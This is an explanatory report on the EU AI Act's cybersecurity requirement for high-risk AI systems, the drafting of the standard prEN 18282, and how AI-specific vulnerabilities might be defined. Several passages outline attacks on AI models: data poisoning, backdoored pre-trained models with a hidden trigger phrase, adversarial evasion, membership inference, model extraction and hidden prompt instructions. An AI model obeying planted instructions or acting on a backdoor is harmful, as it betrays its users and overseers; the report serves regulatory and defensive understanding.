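# Cybersecurity standards for high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act: who writes them, what they must define, and how vulnerabilities are to be identified

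## What does the AI Act demand on cybersecurity, and what does it leave to standards?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, imposes transparency duties on systems such as chatbots, and places no obligations on most other systems. An estimate from the time of the proposal, which the European Commission (the EU's executive) still cites, put the share of AI systems with no obligations at 85%. The heaviest duties short of a ban fall on high-risk AI systems, which may enter the EU market only if they meet a fixed set of requirements, including the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15.

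An AI system counts as high-risk either because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, in eight sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists the existing EU laws that cover the products. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruiters as an example of the first kind and an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery as an example of the second. Borderline cases are harder to classify, and the Commission took comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* until 23 July 2026.

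Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The firm that writes and sells the CV sorter is its provider, and the employer who buys it is a "deployer" with lighter duties. An employer who hires a contractor to build a CV sorter and runs it under the employer's own name is also a provider. Before the system reaches the market, the provider must check it against the requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking, also used on toys and medical devices.

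### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The CE marking is a sign that the AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU product law. Under it, the legislature writes a general duty into the law and standards bodies write the technical detail. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* says that the Act sets "essential requirements" and that harmonised standards supply the specifications for meeting them. On this model, the Act need not describe how to test a neural network, just as a law on lifts need not give the thickness of a cable.

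The European Commission starts the process for a harmonised standard by sending the European standards bodies a formal order, called a standardisation request. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects in the request for the AI Act, including risk management, data quality, robustness and cybersecurity. Experts in a joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, then write the text. Commission officials observe the meetings but do not draft. After the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance against the Act and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

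That citation creates a presumption of conformity under Article 40(1), which means authorities must take a high-risk system that conforms to the cited standard to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. If a cybersecurity standard dealt thoroughly with tampering in training data but left out attacks that extract confidential information, a provider who followed it would have the presumption only for tampering and would still have to prove that its system meets the Act's requirements on extraction attacks. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act, which should make such gaps visible.

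Providers do not have to follow harmonised standards. Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that a provider may use any standard to show conformity, whether European, international or sector-specific, though other standards lack the special legal effect of harmonised ones. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a documented quality management system. If the provider does not apply the harmonised standards in full, or if they do not cover all the relevant requirements, the documentation must set out how else the provider will comply.

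### Article 15, phrase by phrase

Under the general duty in Article 15(1), providers must design and develop high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it "throughout their lifecycle". Accuracy concerns how often the output is right. Robustness, which paragraph 4 covers, concerns unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as those caused by a smudged lens on the surgical camera. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks on the system. The lifecycle requirement matters most for cybersecurity, because attackers learn. A CV sorter that withstood every known attack when it was released may be an easy target two years later, even if its code has not changed.

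The Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without defining that level or how to measure it. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. It does not name cybersecurity, which could be covered only as one of the "other relevant performance metrics". Yet Article 13 requires the provider to state in the instructions for use the level of cybersecurity against which it tested and validated the system. The provider of the CV sorter must therefore report a level to the employer, even though the Act provides no scale for it.

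Paragraph 5 of Article 15 is the core provision, and its three sentences serve different purposes. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text.

Under the opening sentence, a high-risk system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who use "system vulnerabilities" to change its use, outputs or performance. An attacker changes the CV sorter's output by moving one application from the bottom of the pile to the top, and changes its performance by making it work worse for every applicant. An outside hacker is plainly an unauthorised third party. A job applicant is a less clear case, since the employer invited the applicant to submit a CV, though not one engineered to fool the ranking. It would still be odd to exclude that applicant, because deceptive inputs usually arrive through the ordinary input channel and the same paragraph of the Act lists them among the attacks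 a provider must deal with.

Recital 76 helps interpret the rest of the sentence. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law; they guide interpretation but create no duties. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties where the article has "unauthorised" ones. It also widens the harm to include changes to the system's "behaviour" and attempts to "compromise their security properties". This is useful because someone who extracts personal data from a model has not altered its use, outputs or performance, so the opening sentence alone would not cover the attack. The recital covers attacks on AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, and on the system's other digital assets and underlying computing infrastructure. "System vulnerabilities" is therefore a broad category that includes a stolen administrator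 password as well as a manipulated training set.

Paragraph 5 then requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so what counts as appropriate can vary with both. An attack on the surgical system could injure a patient within seconds, while an attack on the CV sorter could deprive somebody of a job interview, so the surgical system's provider should expect to do more. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The duty of resilience against attacks in paragraph 5 isn't qualified in this way, but the word "appropriate" gives providers some leeway in how they meet it.

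The last sentence narrows from system vulnerabilities to "AI specific vulnerabilities". For these the provider's solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" a list of attacks. The Act does not explain the five verbs, but an example gives them a plausible sense. Suppose an attacker wants to slip false records into the data from which the CV sorter learns:

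- To prevent the attack, the provider restricts who can add records and checks where they come from.
- To detect it, the provider screens the data for suspicious patterns and watches for unexplained shifts in the rankings.
- To respond, it suspends the affected model and warns the employers who use it.
- To resolve the problem, it removes the false records and trains the model again.
- To control for attacks that get past all of this, it limits what they can achieve, for instance by having a recruiter look at a sample of the rejected applications.

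A provider who only builds barriers has done perhaps a fifth of what the sentence describes. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article keeps only one of the five verbs, "prevent". The summary has no legal force, and a provider who relied on it alone would miss the other four.

### The listed attacks

The list after the verbs has five items, including data poisoning, an attack that manipulates the data a model learns from. Somebody with access to the CV sorter's training records could add hundreds of invented hiring decisions in which graduates of one college always got the job, and the model would learn to favour that college.

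The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean attacks on pre-trained components. Few providers build a model from scratch. The firm behind the CV sorter, for example, might download someone else's language model and adapt it to the task. If an attacker has planted a hidden rule in that model that gives a high score to any CV containing a certain rare phrase, the product is compromised before the firm writes any code.

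In a model evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and gives it adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make it err. In the surgical case, someone who can interfere with the camera feed might alter the image so slightly that the surgeon doesn't notice, but the model labels an artery as tissue that is safe to cut.

Confidentiality attacks extract information. Recital 76 mentions one kind, membership inference, in which the attacker queries a trained model to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the surgical model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Other confidentiality attacks target the model itself, for example by collecting enough of its answers to build a copy.

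It is unclear what "model flaws", the final item, covers, because the Act does not define the term. The other items are attacks or the tools of attacks, whereas a flaw is a condition of the model. One example might be a CV sorter that has learned to rate longer CVs more highly, since any applicant who discovers this can exploit it. The legislature may or may not have had such cases in mind. The Commission's summary of Article 15 mentions the other four items but omits this one.

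### What is missing

Article 3 of the Act defines dozens of terms, including "sandbox plan" and "publicly accessible space", but not "system vulnerabilities" or "AI specific vulnerabilities". Recital 77, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives data poisoning as an example of the latter but doesn't define the category's limits. This matters because the requirement for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the listed attacks applies only to AI-specific vulnerabilities. For all others, the Act sets only a general duty of resilience and requires that solutions be "appropriate".

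The Act also sets no procedure for finding vulnerabilities. Article 15(5) requires solutions "to address" them, which presupposes that someone has already looked for them. Articles 17 and 9 come close to setting a procedure. Article 17 requires the provider to document its test and validation procedures and how often it will carry them out, but not what the tests should search for. Article 9 requires a risk management system for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can work backwards indirectly from such a risk to a weakness in the model, but considering patients' rights will not lead it to test for membership inference if it does not know that such attacks exist.

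Together, the two omissions can benefit careless providers. Suppose two firms sell CV sorters. One spends months attacking its own model, finds a dozen weaknesses, fixes ten and documents the other two. The other runs a standard software scan and records that it found nothing. The second firm's file looks cleaner, and an inspector would find no explicit statement in Article 15 that its search was inadequate.

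In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine these provisions against the research literature on machine learning. They recommend that the technical standards define both terms and mandate a process for identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities. The process seems to matter at least as much as the definitions, because a careless firm with only a definition could still report that it had found nothing that met it.

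Standards are an imperfect place for either, though. A standard is voluntary, so a process it "mandates" binds only the providers who choose to follow it. A definition in a standard also cannot change the meaning of the Act, which is for the courts to settle. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these could explain both terms, but following guidelines gives no presumption of conformity. As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which do give that presumption. It may do so only when the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, delivered something that does not comply with the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights, and when no citation of a suitable standard is in prospect. While the standards bodies are at work (a draft cybersecurity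 standard went out for comment in May 2026), the proposal by Nolte and colleagues points to the instrument that most providers will use.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the Act in dozens of places, but it left Article 15 unchanged and did not define either kind of vulnerability. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

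It did move the dates on which the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, start to apply. For the uses in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in the products of Annex I, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The recitals give the late arrival of standards as a main reason, alongside delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had originally proposed that the rules start to apply a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in any case. The adopted text drops that mechanism and keeps fixed dates, so the duty in Article 15 will start even if the cybersecurity standard is late again.

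Some systems will have to comply later, or never. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. The CV sorter that goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps its design never has to meet Article 15, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case its provider has until 2 August 2030 to comply. Machinery is no longer covered by the main regime, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate EU law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the other products in Annex I, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

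The rules on standards changed less. A new subparagraph in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with the AI Act and the product laws of Annex I together. The Commission must still request standards for all the high-risk requirements, because in the Official Journal version the subparagraph "is added" to the existing text. Osborne Clarke had questioned whether it replaced the older wording, which contained that duty. A new Article 42(3) repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, on when satisfying that law counts towards compliance with Article 15.

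### If there is no standard to follow

A provider must comply even without a harmonised standard, and Article 43 determines who checks compliance, depending on the kind of system. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may either assess itself or use a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. If no standard or common specification exists, or if the provider has applied the standard only in part, it must use a notified body, which adds time and fees.

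In the other seven areas of Annex III, which include the CV sorter, the provider assesses its own product whether or not a standard exists, and no outsider reviews the result before the product goes on sale. The surgical system follows the procedure in medical device law, and that assessment also covers the requirements of Article 15. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) keeps that option only for manufacturers who have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The same paragraph also provides that a high-risk AI component is not in itself a reason to require an outside assessor, and it is not obvious how the two rules fit together.

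The provider must prove the same things no matter who does the assessment. It must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, record the means it used in place of a standard, keep the file for ten years, and demonstrate conformity whenever a national authority makes a reasoned request. For Article 15(5), the provider must in practice choose a working definition of an AI-specific vulnerability, describe how it looked for such vulnerabilities, and argue that its measures were appropriate to the risk. An authority can reject the argument if it finds the definition too narrow or the search too shallow, but its own case will have to rely on the same undefined terms.

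## Who writes the cybersecurity standard, and how far has it got?

The draft standard prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems", is the document most likely to define those terms in practice. A working group of JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on artificial intelligence, wrote it. National standards bodies comment and vote on it, and the European Commission decides whether it gains legal effect. In late October 2026 it was still in development, so no provider could rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

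### Who decides what

According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the request sets the standards' subjects, deadline and conditions, and the Commission assesses each finished text against it before citing the text. The Commission also planned to assess the AI standards earlier, before they went out for comment, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows the committee's work. An early check is sensible because a rejection at the end would send a finished text back to its drafters.

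CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse a request. If they accept, they organise the drafting and publish the result. CENELEC handles electrical engineering and CEN most other fields. The members of both are national standards organisations. The cover of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists members from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Once the draft becomes a European standard, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

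Danish Standards runs the secretariat of JTC 21, and the committee's Working Group 5 is responsible for the cybersecurity text. The group's remit, as stated in CEN's *WG 5*, is very loose: to "explore ways and means" of meeting the specific needs of AI systems in cybersecurity standardisation. The real limits on its work come from the Commission's request and the national members. Hallensleben (2025), who chaired JTC 21 at the time, described the structure in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* as three tiers, with the international bodies ISO and IEC at the top, JTC 21 in the middle and national committees below. In Germany, for example, DIN (2026) has assigned prEN 18282 to its national committee on AI applications.

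National members have the votes. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, which covers another JTC 21 standard, explains that they get twelve weeks to vote and comment on a draft during the stage called the "enquiry". He counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in the committee, including ETUC and the consumer group ANEC, and these may also comment. A company or university without that status has to go through its national body.

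ISO and IEC influence the text mainly by supplying material for it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), CEN and CENELEC set up the committee partly to support the work of the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. The Commission lets JTC 21 build on international standards only where they are compatible with the AI Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. Working Group 5 adapted its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090, an unfinished international standard on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026 the group still cited it as a Draft International Standard, the stage at which ISO and IEC members vote and comment, so the original definitions could still change.

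ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, give advice but have no vote in JTC 21. ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) came out two months before the first request. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* describes the characteristics the standards should have. Drafters have good reason to heed the JRC because the Commission decides whether to cite the standards.

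### Why CEN and CENELEC, and not ETSI?

EU law recognises a third European standards body, ETSI, which covers telecommunications. On subject matter, ETSI was an obvious candidate to write the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. It has its own committee on securing AI, and in September 2025 it invited comments on *prEN 304 223* (2025), a separate draft standard on baseline security for AI models and systems.

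The Commission's 2025 request gives no reason for leaving ETSI out. Continuity is part of the explanation, since the request continues work that CEN and CENELEC accepted in 2023, but it doesn't explain why ETSI was left out then. The title of a May 2022 draft referred to "the European Standardisation Organisations" in general, so the Commission may have narrowed the list before it adopted the first request. One possible explanation is ETSI's structure, though this is a guess that the 2025 request doesn't confirm. Companies join ETSI directly, whereas CEN and CENELEC work through national bodies, and the Commission attaches weight to balanced representation and the involvement of public authorities.

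The Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate", particularly for the cybersecurity standard and the testing and validation of high-risk systems. They must also try to set up ways of cooperating with ETSI and report on how they have used its work. A provider who follows only ETSI's own standard gets no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission did not request that standard for this purpose.

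### What the Commission ordered

The Commission has requested the standards twice. The first request, M/593 of May 2023, was based on the proposal for the AI Act. The second, M/613 of 23 June 2025, repealed and replaced the first to match the adopted Act and set a new deadline. Both requests list the same ten subjects, with cybersecurity eighth, but their instructions on cybersecurity differ.

An earlier version of those instructions appears in BSI's *NWIP Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the British standards body's copy of the proposal to start work on the standard. The proposal attributes the passage to a draft request of May 2022, but the passage must be somewhat later because it cites a Commission document of September 2022. In that version, the standards had to include measures against attacks on AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, and deal with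 attempts to exploit weaknesses in a system's other digital assets "or the underlying ICT infrastructure".

M/613 is shorter. It requires the specifications to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(5) of the AI Act, and the drafters must take due account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. It drops the explicit mention of infrastructure, which probably makes little legal difference because the general duty that opens Article 15(5) is one of the elements to cover.

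The scope of prEN 18282 is narrower. Most of it repeats the second and third sentences of Article 15(5), with the same five verbs and the same list of attacks. The drafters added organisational solutions to the technical ones and promised "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a "vulnerability-related goal", which would improve on the Act if they prove usable. But the scope leaves out the general duty in the opening sentence of Article 15(5), and the introduction limits the document to AI-specific aspects and excludes conventional cybersecurity. DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026) describes the project in the same way.

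The Commission ordered a standard for the whole of Article 15(5), but Working Group 5 has drafted one for only part of it. The Commission's request, M/613, allows this if the standard lists what is missing in its Annex Z, which maps clauses to articles. Even if the Commission accepts the partial standard, the CV sorter's provider would still need other evidence that it had guarded against a stolen administrator password. None of the other nine subjects in the request is cybersecurity, so another standard written under it is unlikely to close the gap.

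Several general conditions in M/613 also bear on how freely the group can write:

- Standards may not contradict the Act's definitions. They may define terms that the Act leaves undefined, provided the result does not contradict the legislature's intent. Working Group 5 can therefore say what an AI-specific vulnerability is.
- Where applicable, standards must include testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria. A clause that merely told providers to "consider" adversarial attacks would be hard to square with this.
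- Standards must reflect the state of the art, by which the Commission means accepted good practice and not necessarily research "still in an experimental stage". In AI security, where researchers often publish an attack long before anyone has a dependable defence, the group could use this to leave out the newest threats.
- Drafters should avoid chains in which one standard sends the reader to a second and the second to a third. The draft has no normative references at all, meaning references to other documents that a user must also apply.

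The draft is nonetheless meant to be used alongside the other harmonised standards, such as those on risk management. JTC 21 is preparing a technical report on how the standards fit together, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

### From work item to enquiry

A European standard begins as a work item, which the members must approve. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reported in September 2024 that the vote on the cybersecurity item had taken place. By then, some 16 months had passed since the first request, and about seven remained before its deadline. The same month, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of "significant delays" across the programme.

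The European Commission first set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. M/613 then extended it to 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the date of the decision, and they missed that too. The second deadline was never realistic for the cybersecurity standard, because its draft reached the enquiry stage only in spring 2026.

In October 2025 the technical boards that supervise the work adopted an "exceptional package of measures" for the AI standards, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), small groups could take over drafting, and CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard after a positive enquiry without a second, formal vote.

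The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the standards catalogue. National bodies then collected comments in their own countries. The Finnish consultation on CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) ended on 9 July, and DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July. Both dates fell before the end of the enquiry, which left each national body time to combine the comments and decide its vote. If the usual twelve weeks applied, the votes were due on 30 July.

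### From comments to citation

After the enquiry, Working Group 5 has to go through the comments, decide which to accept and revise the text. This can take longer than the enquiry, and outsiders see little of it. (On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the development of these standards.)

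The members then normally hold a formal vote on the revised text. The October 2025 measures allow CEN and CENELEC to skip this vote, which saves months. But the members would then have voted only on the May draft, and if the comments led to substantial changes, providers would be following a text that the members had never approved in that form. CEN and CENELEC may still hold the formal vote, as they did for the first AI Act standard to be finished.

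Publication by CEN and CENELEC makes the document a European standard, but the presumption of conformity still has to wait for the Commission's citation.

EN 18286, which covers the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act, is the standard that has completed the whole process. Its dates are the best available comparison for the cybersecurity draft.

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 (quality management) | prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) |
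|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry opens | CEN and CENELEC | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Enquiry closes | National members | 22 January 2026 | 30 July 2026, if it lasted twelve weeks |
| Formal vote closes | National members | 11 June 2026 | No date known; CEN and CENELEC may skip the vote |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | Forecast for 4 August 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Citation | Commission | Announced 19 October 2026 | None yet |

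On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. CEN seems to have issued the text some weeks earlier. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, online by 2 September, listed EN 18286:2026 separately from the standards still under development, which included prEN 18282. A provider who follows EN 18286 now has a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for the cybersecurity of its product.

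### Is January 2027 realistic?

The forecast of 12 January 2027 comes from a catalogue entry made at the enquiry stage, and such forecasts can change. When EN 18286 was at the same stage, the entry for CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) gave 31 January 2027 as the publication date. The later entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) gave a date almost six months earlier. The cybersecurity draft, by contrast, has so far been delayed.

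If prEN 18282 takes as long from the opening of its enquiry as EN 18286 did, a formal vote would close in mid-December 2026, with publication in early February 2027 and citation in late April. January is possible, particularly without a formal vote, but a little optimistic. The estimate also assumes that the comments are no harder to resolve than those on quality management. That is doubtful, because quality management has decades of standards behind it, while Working Group 5 has to write requirements for attacks that may have no good defence. Of the standards it had requested, the European Commission had cited only EN 18286 by 21 October 2026. The others, including prEN 18282, were still in development.

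If the standard is cited in late April, providers of Annex III systems, such as the CV sorter, will have about seven months before Article 15 applies to them on 2 December 2027. A firm that waited for the citation before designing its tests would struggle to be ready in time, so most will have to work from the draft and adjust later. The surgical system's provider has until August 2028 and can more easily wait.

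M/613 expires on 28 February 2027. If CEN and CENELEC deliver on the forecast date, they will have about seven weeks to spare. If the work moves at the pace of EN 18286, they will have less than three. A harmonised standard must be one the Commission has requested, so if the work ran past February, the Commission would probably have to extend the request or issue another. It has done so once already, and a lapse seems more of an administrative inconvenience than a threat to the standard.

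### If the standard is late or inadequate

The stronger fallback is the Commission's power to adopt common specifications under Article 41. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 40 and 42 but leaves Article 41 unchanged.

One of the conditions for common specifications is met, because CEN and CENELEC did not deliver the cybersecurity standard by 31 August 2025. The other is that no suitable standard has been cited and no citation is expected "within a reasonable period". The Commission would struggle to argue this now, because a complete draft has passed its comment stage and has a publication date in the catalogue. That would change if the members rejected the draft, or if the Commission found it so far from the request that it had to be rewritten. Because of the gap on conventional cybersecurity, the Commission might also cite prEN 18282 for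 only the AI-specific part of Article 15(5). It could then argue that no standard was in prospect for the rest of Article 15(5) and adopt common specifications for it.

The procedure also takes time. Under Article 41, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, before adopting common specifications the Commission must tell the EU's standardisation committee that the conditions are met, consult an advisory forum of stakeholders, and put its draft to a committee of member states. A provider that doesn't follow common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which makes them harder to depart from than a harmonised standard. They are also temporary, because the Commission must repeal the overlapping parts once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

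Guidelines under Article 96 carry no presumption of conformity, but they are easier to produce, and the Commission can issue them without waiting for the standards bodies to fail. If the guidelines described a reasonable search for vulnerabilities, an inspector would probably give that description considerable weight.

The 2026 amendment made modest changes to the Commission's duties on guidance. The Commission must now involve the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, when it issues guidelines. By 1 August 2027, it must also explain how firms can combine the AI Act's risk and quality management duties with those in other product laws. The guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which would deal with cybersecurity, have no such deadline. A recital merely urges the Commission to have its supporting measures in place "in due time".

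## What is an AI-specific vulnerability?

In ordinary security work, a vulnerability is usually a mistake that an attacker can exploit and a developer can fix, such as a login page that accepts a blank password. Many attacks on AI models exploit no such mistake. The model behaves as its training led it to, and the attacker finds an input, or a series of questions, that takes advantage of that behavior. So "vulnerability" needs to be defined before "AI-specific vulnerability" can be.

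### When nothing is broken

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program runs the worldwide catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one a number. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition adds conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

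Older CVE definitions of a vulnerability were narrower. *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), still gives one that requires a weakness in "the computational logic (e.g., code)" and describes the usual fix as a code change. An archived CVE Program glossary required a "flaw" in a component.

Article 3 of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product with digital elements that a cyber threat can exploit. ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary standard for information security, defines it as a weakness of an asset or control that one or more threats can exploit. Guidance from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, notes that definitions from NIST, the US standards agency, also cover security procedures and internal controls.

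These differences matter for the surgical system, whose model labels an artery as safe to cut after an attacker slightly alters the camera image. The older CVE wording fits this case badly because no line of code is wrong, and it is debatable whether the model has a "flaw". The CRA's term "susceptibility" easily covers the case. ISO/IEC 27000 also covers it, since the model is an asset and its sensitivity to tiny changes is a weakness. The current CVE definition applies too, provided the attack violates a security policy, such as a rule that nobody outside the operating team may influence what the surgeon sees.

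The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models and the software that runs them, disagrees about such cases. It argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that a model that misreads a doctored image or reveals who was in its training data is performing normal inference, and that the application around it should have limited access or caught the malicious queries. NVIDIA compares this to an attack in which someone extracts data from a database through carefully built queries. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed on the queries. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data, because the result is a particular compromised file that users can identify and replace.

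The CVE Program's rules partly support NVIDIA's argument. Under those rules, the ability to get around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific defect. Some machine learning models, such as spam filters, are inherently imperfect detectors. A catalogue number for "this model can be fooled" would indeed help nobody, because every model can be fooled. But NVIDIA's argument is about which problems should get a number, and it does not settle what a legal duty to protect patients requires.

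The list of attacks in Article 15(5) largely settles the dispute. Nolte and colleagues, who use the first half of the CVE definition as their working definition, point out that the listed attacks exploit "the default properties of a properly functioning ML model". A standard that defined a vulnerability as a malfunction would contradict the Act it is meant to support, because it would exclude adversarial examples and most confidentiality attacks, both of which the Act names.

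### Does the draft standard define either term?

It is not publicly known whether prEN 18282 defines "vulnerability" or "AI-specific vulnerability". The free preview of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), stops at entry 3.2.24, "integrity". The entries are in roughly alphabetical order, so a definition of "vulnerability" would appear only in the full document.

The preview shows the complete list of terms taken from EU legislation. "Vulnerability" is not on it, although the drafters borrowed the CRA's definition of cybersecurity risk for the same list. The draft leaves "conventional cybersecurity" out of scope and defines it, circularly, as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity". A provider needs to know what "AI-specific" means to work out what the draft excludes, but none of the definitions visible in the preview explains it.

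The introduction comes closest to explaining the term, by focusing on cybersecurity aspects that "arise from the characteristics of AI systems". Three other parts may define the category more precisely. Clause 7.3 is titled "Scope of AI-specific vulnerabilities", Annex A.10 gives examples, and Annex D lists AI-specific assets. Annex D is normative, so it is part of the requirements, while Annex A is only guidance. The contents page suggests that the drafters defined the category by listing what belongs to it. A list can work well for familiar cases but gives little help with weaknesses the drafters did not anticipate.

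### Sorting by component or by attack

Article 15(5) suggests sorting vulnerabilities by component. It lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model, which Nolte and colleagues read as examples of components where AI-specific vulnerabilities occur. They add that other components may have them too. Sorting by component is easy to apply, since the CV sorter's provider could list its data sets and models in an afternoon.

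A component list can mislead because an attack may damage one part of a system by exploiting a weakness elsewhere. If someone steals an administrator's password and edits the CV sorter's training records, the damaged component is on the Act's list, but the weakness is a badly protected password, and the remedy is the same as for a payroll system. A component list can also be too short. Some language-model products look up documents while they work, and an attacker can plant false information in those documents without touching the training data. The drafters seem to have noticed this, because their definition of data poisoning includes data used in retrieval.

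Clause 10 of the draft groups security measures by type of attack, using the Act's own terms, from data poisoning to model flaws, and adds a heading for threats to generative AI. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last revised in 2025, is also organized by attack. Its main classes for models that predict or classify are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative models, it adds attacks through prompts, including instructions hidden in documents.

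Such headings are useful for planning defences but less useful for deciding what counts as a vulnerability, because the same kind of attack can exploit different weaknesses. A competitor could steal the CV sorter's model by sending it thousands of CVs and training a copy on the scores, or by downloading the model file from an unprotected server. The first method exploits the fact that a model's answers reveal how it works, while the second exploits the server's lack of protection.

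### Sorting by type of weakness

Security practitioners usually sort vulnerabilities by the underlying weakness. The US non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the types of weakness that cause the individual vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue. For example, a forgotten password check in one product has a CVE entry, and the general weakness, "missing authorization", has a CWE entry.

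The CVE Program doesn't need to distinguish AI-specific vulnerabilities from others. Its rules forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from treating the type of technology, including AI, as the sole basis for a decision. They only have to decide whether something is a vulnerability, though that is difficult in itself. The programme published a post on AI-related cases in February 2025, and its AI Working Group has drafted a playbook on when such cases should get a number. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications built around AI models, not in the models.

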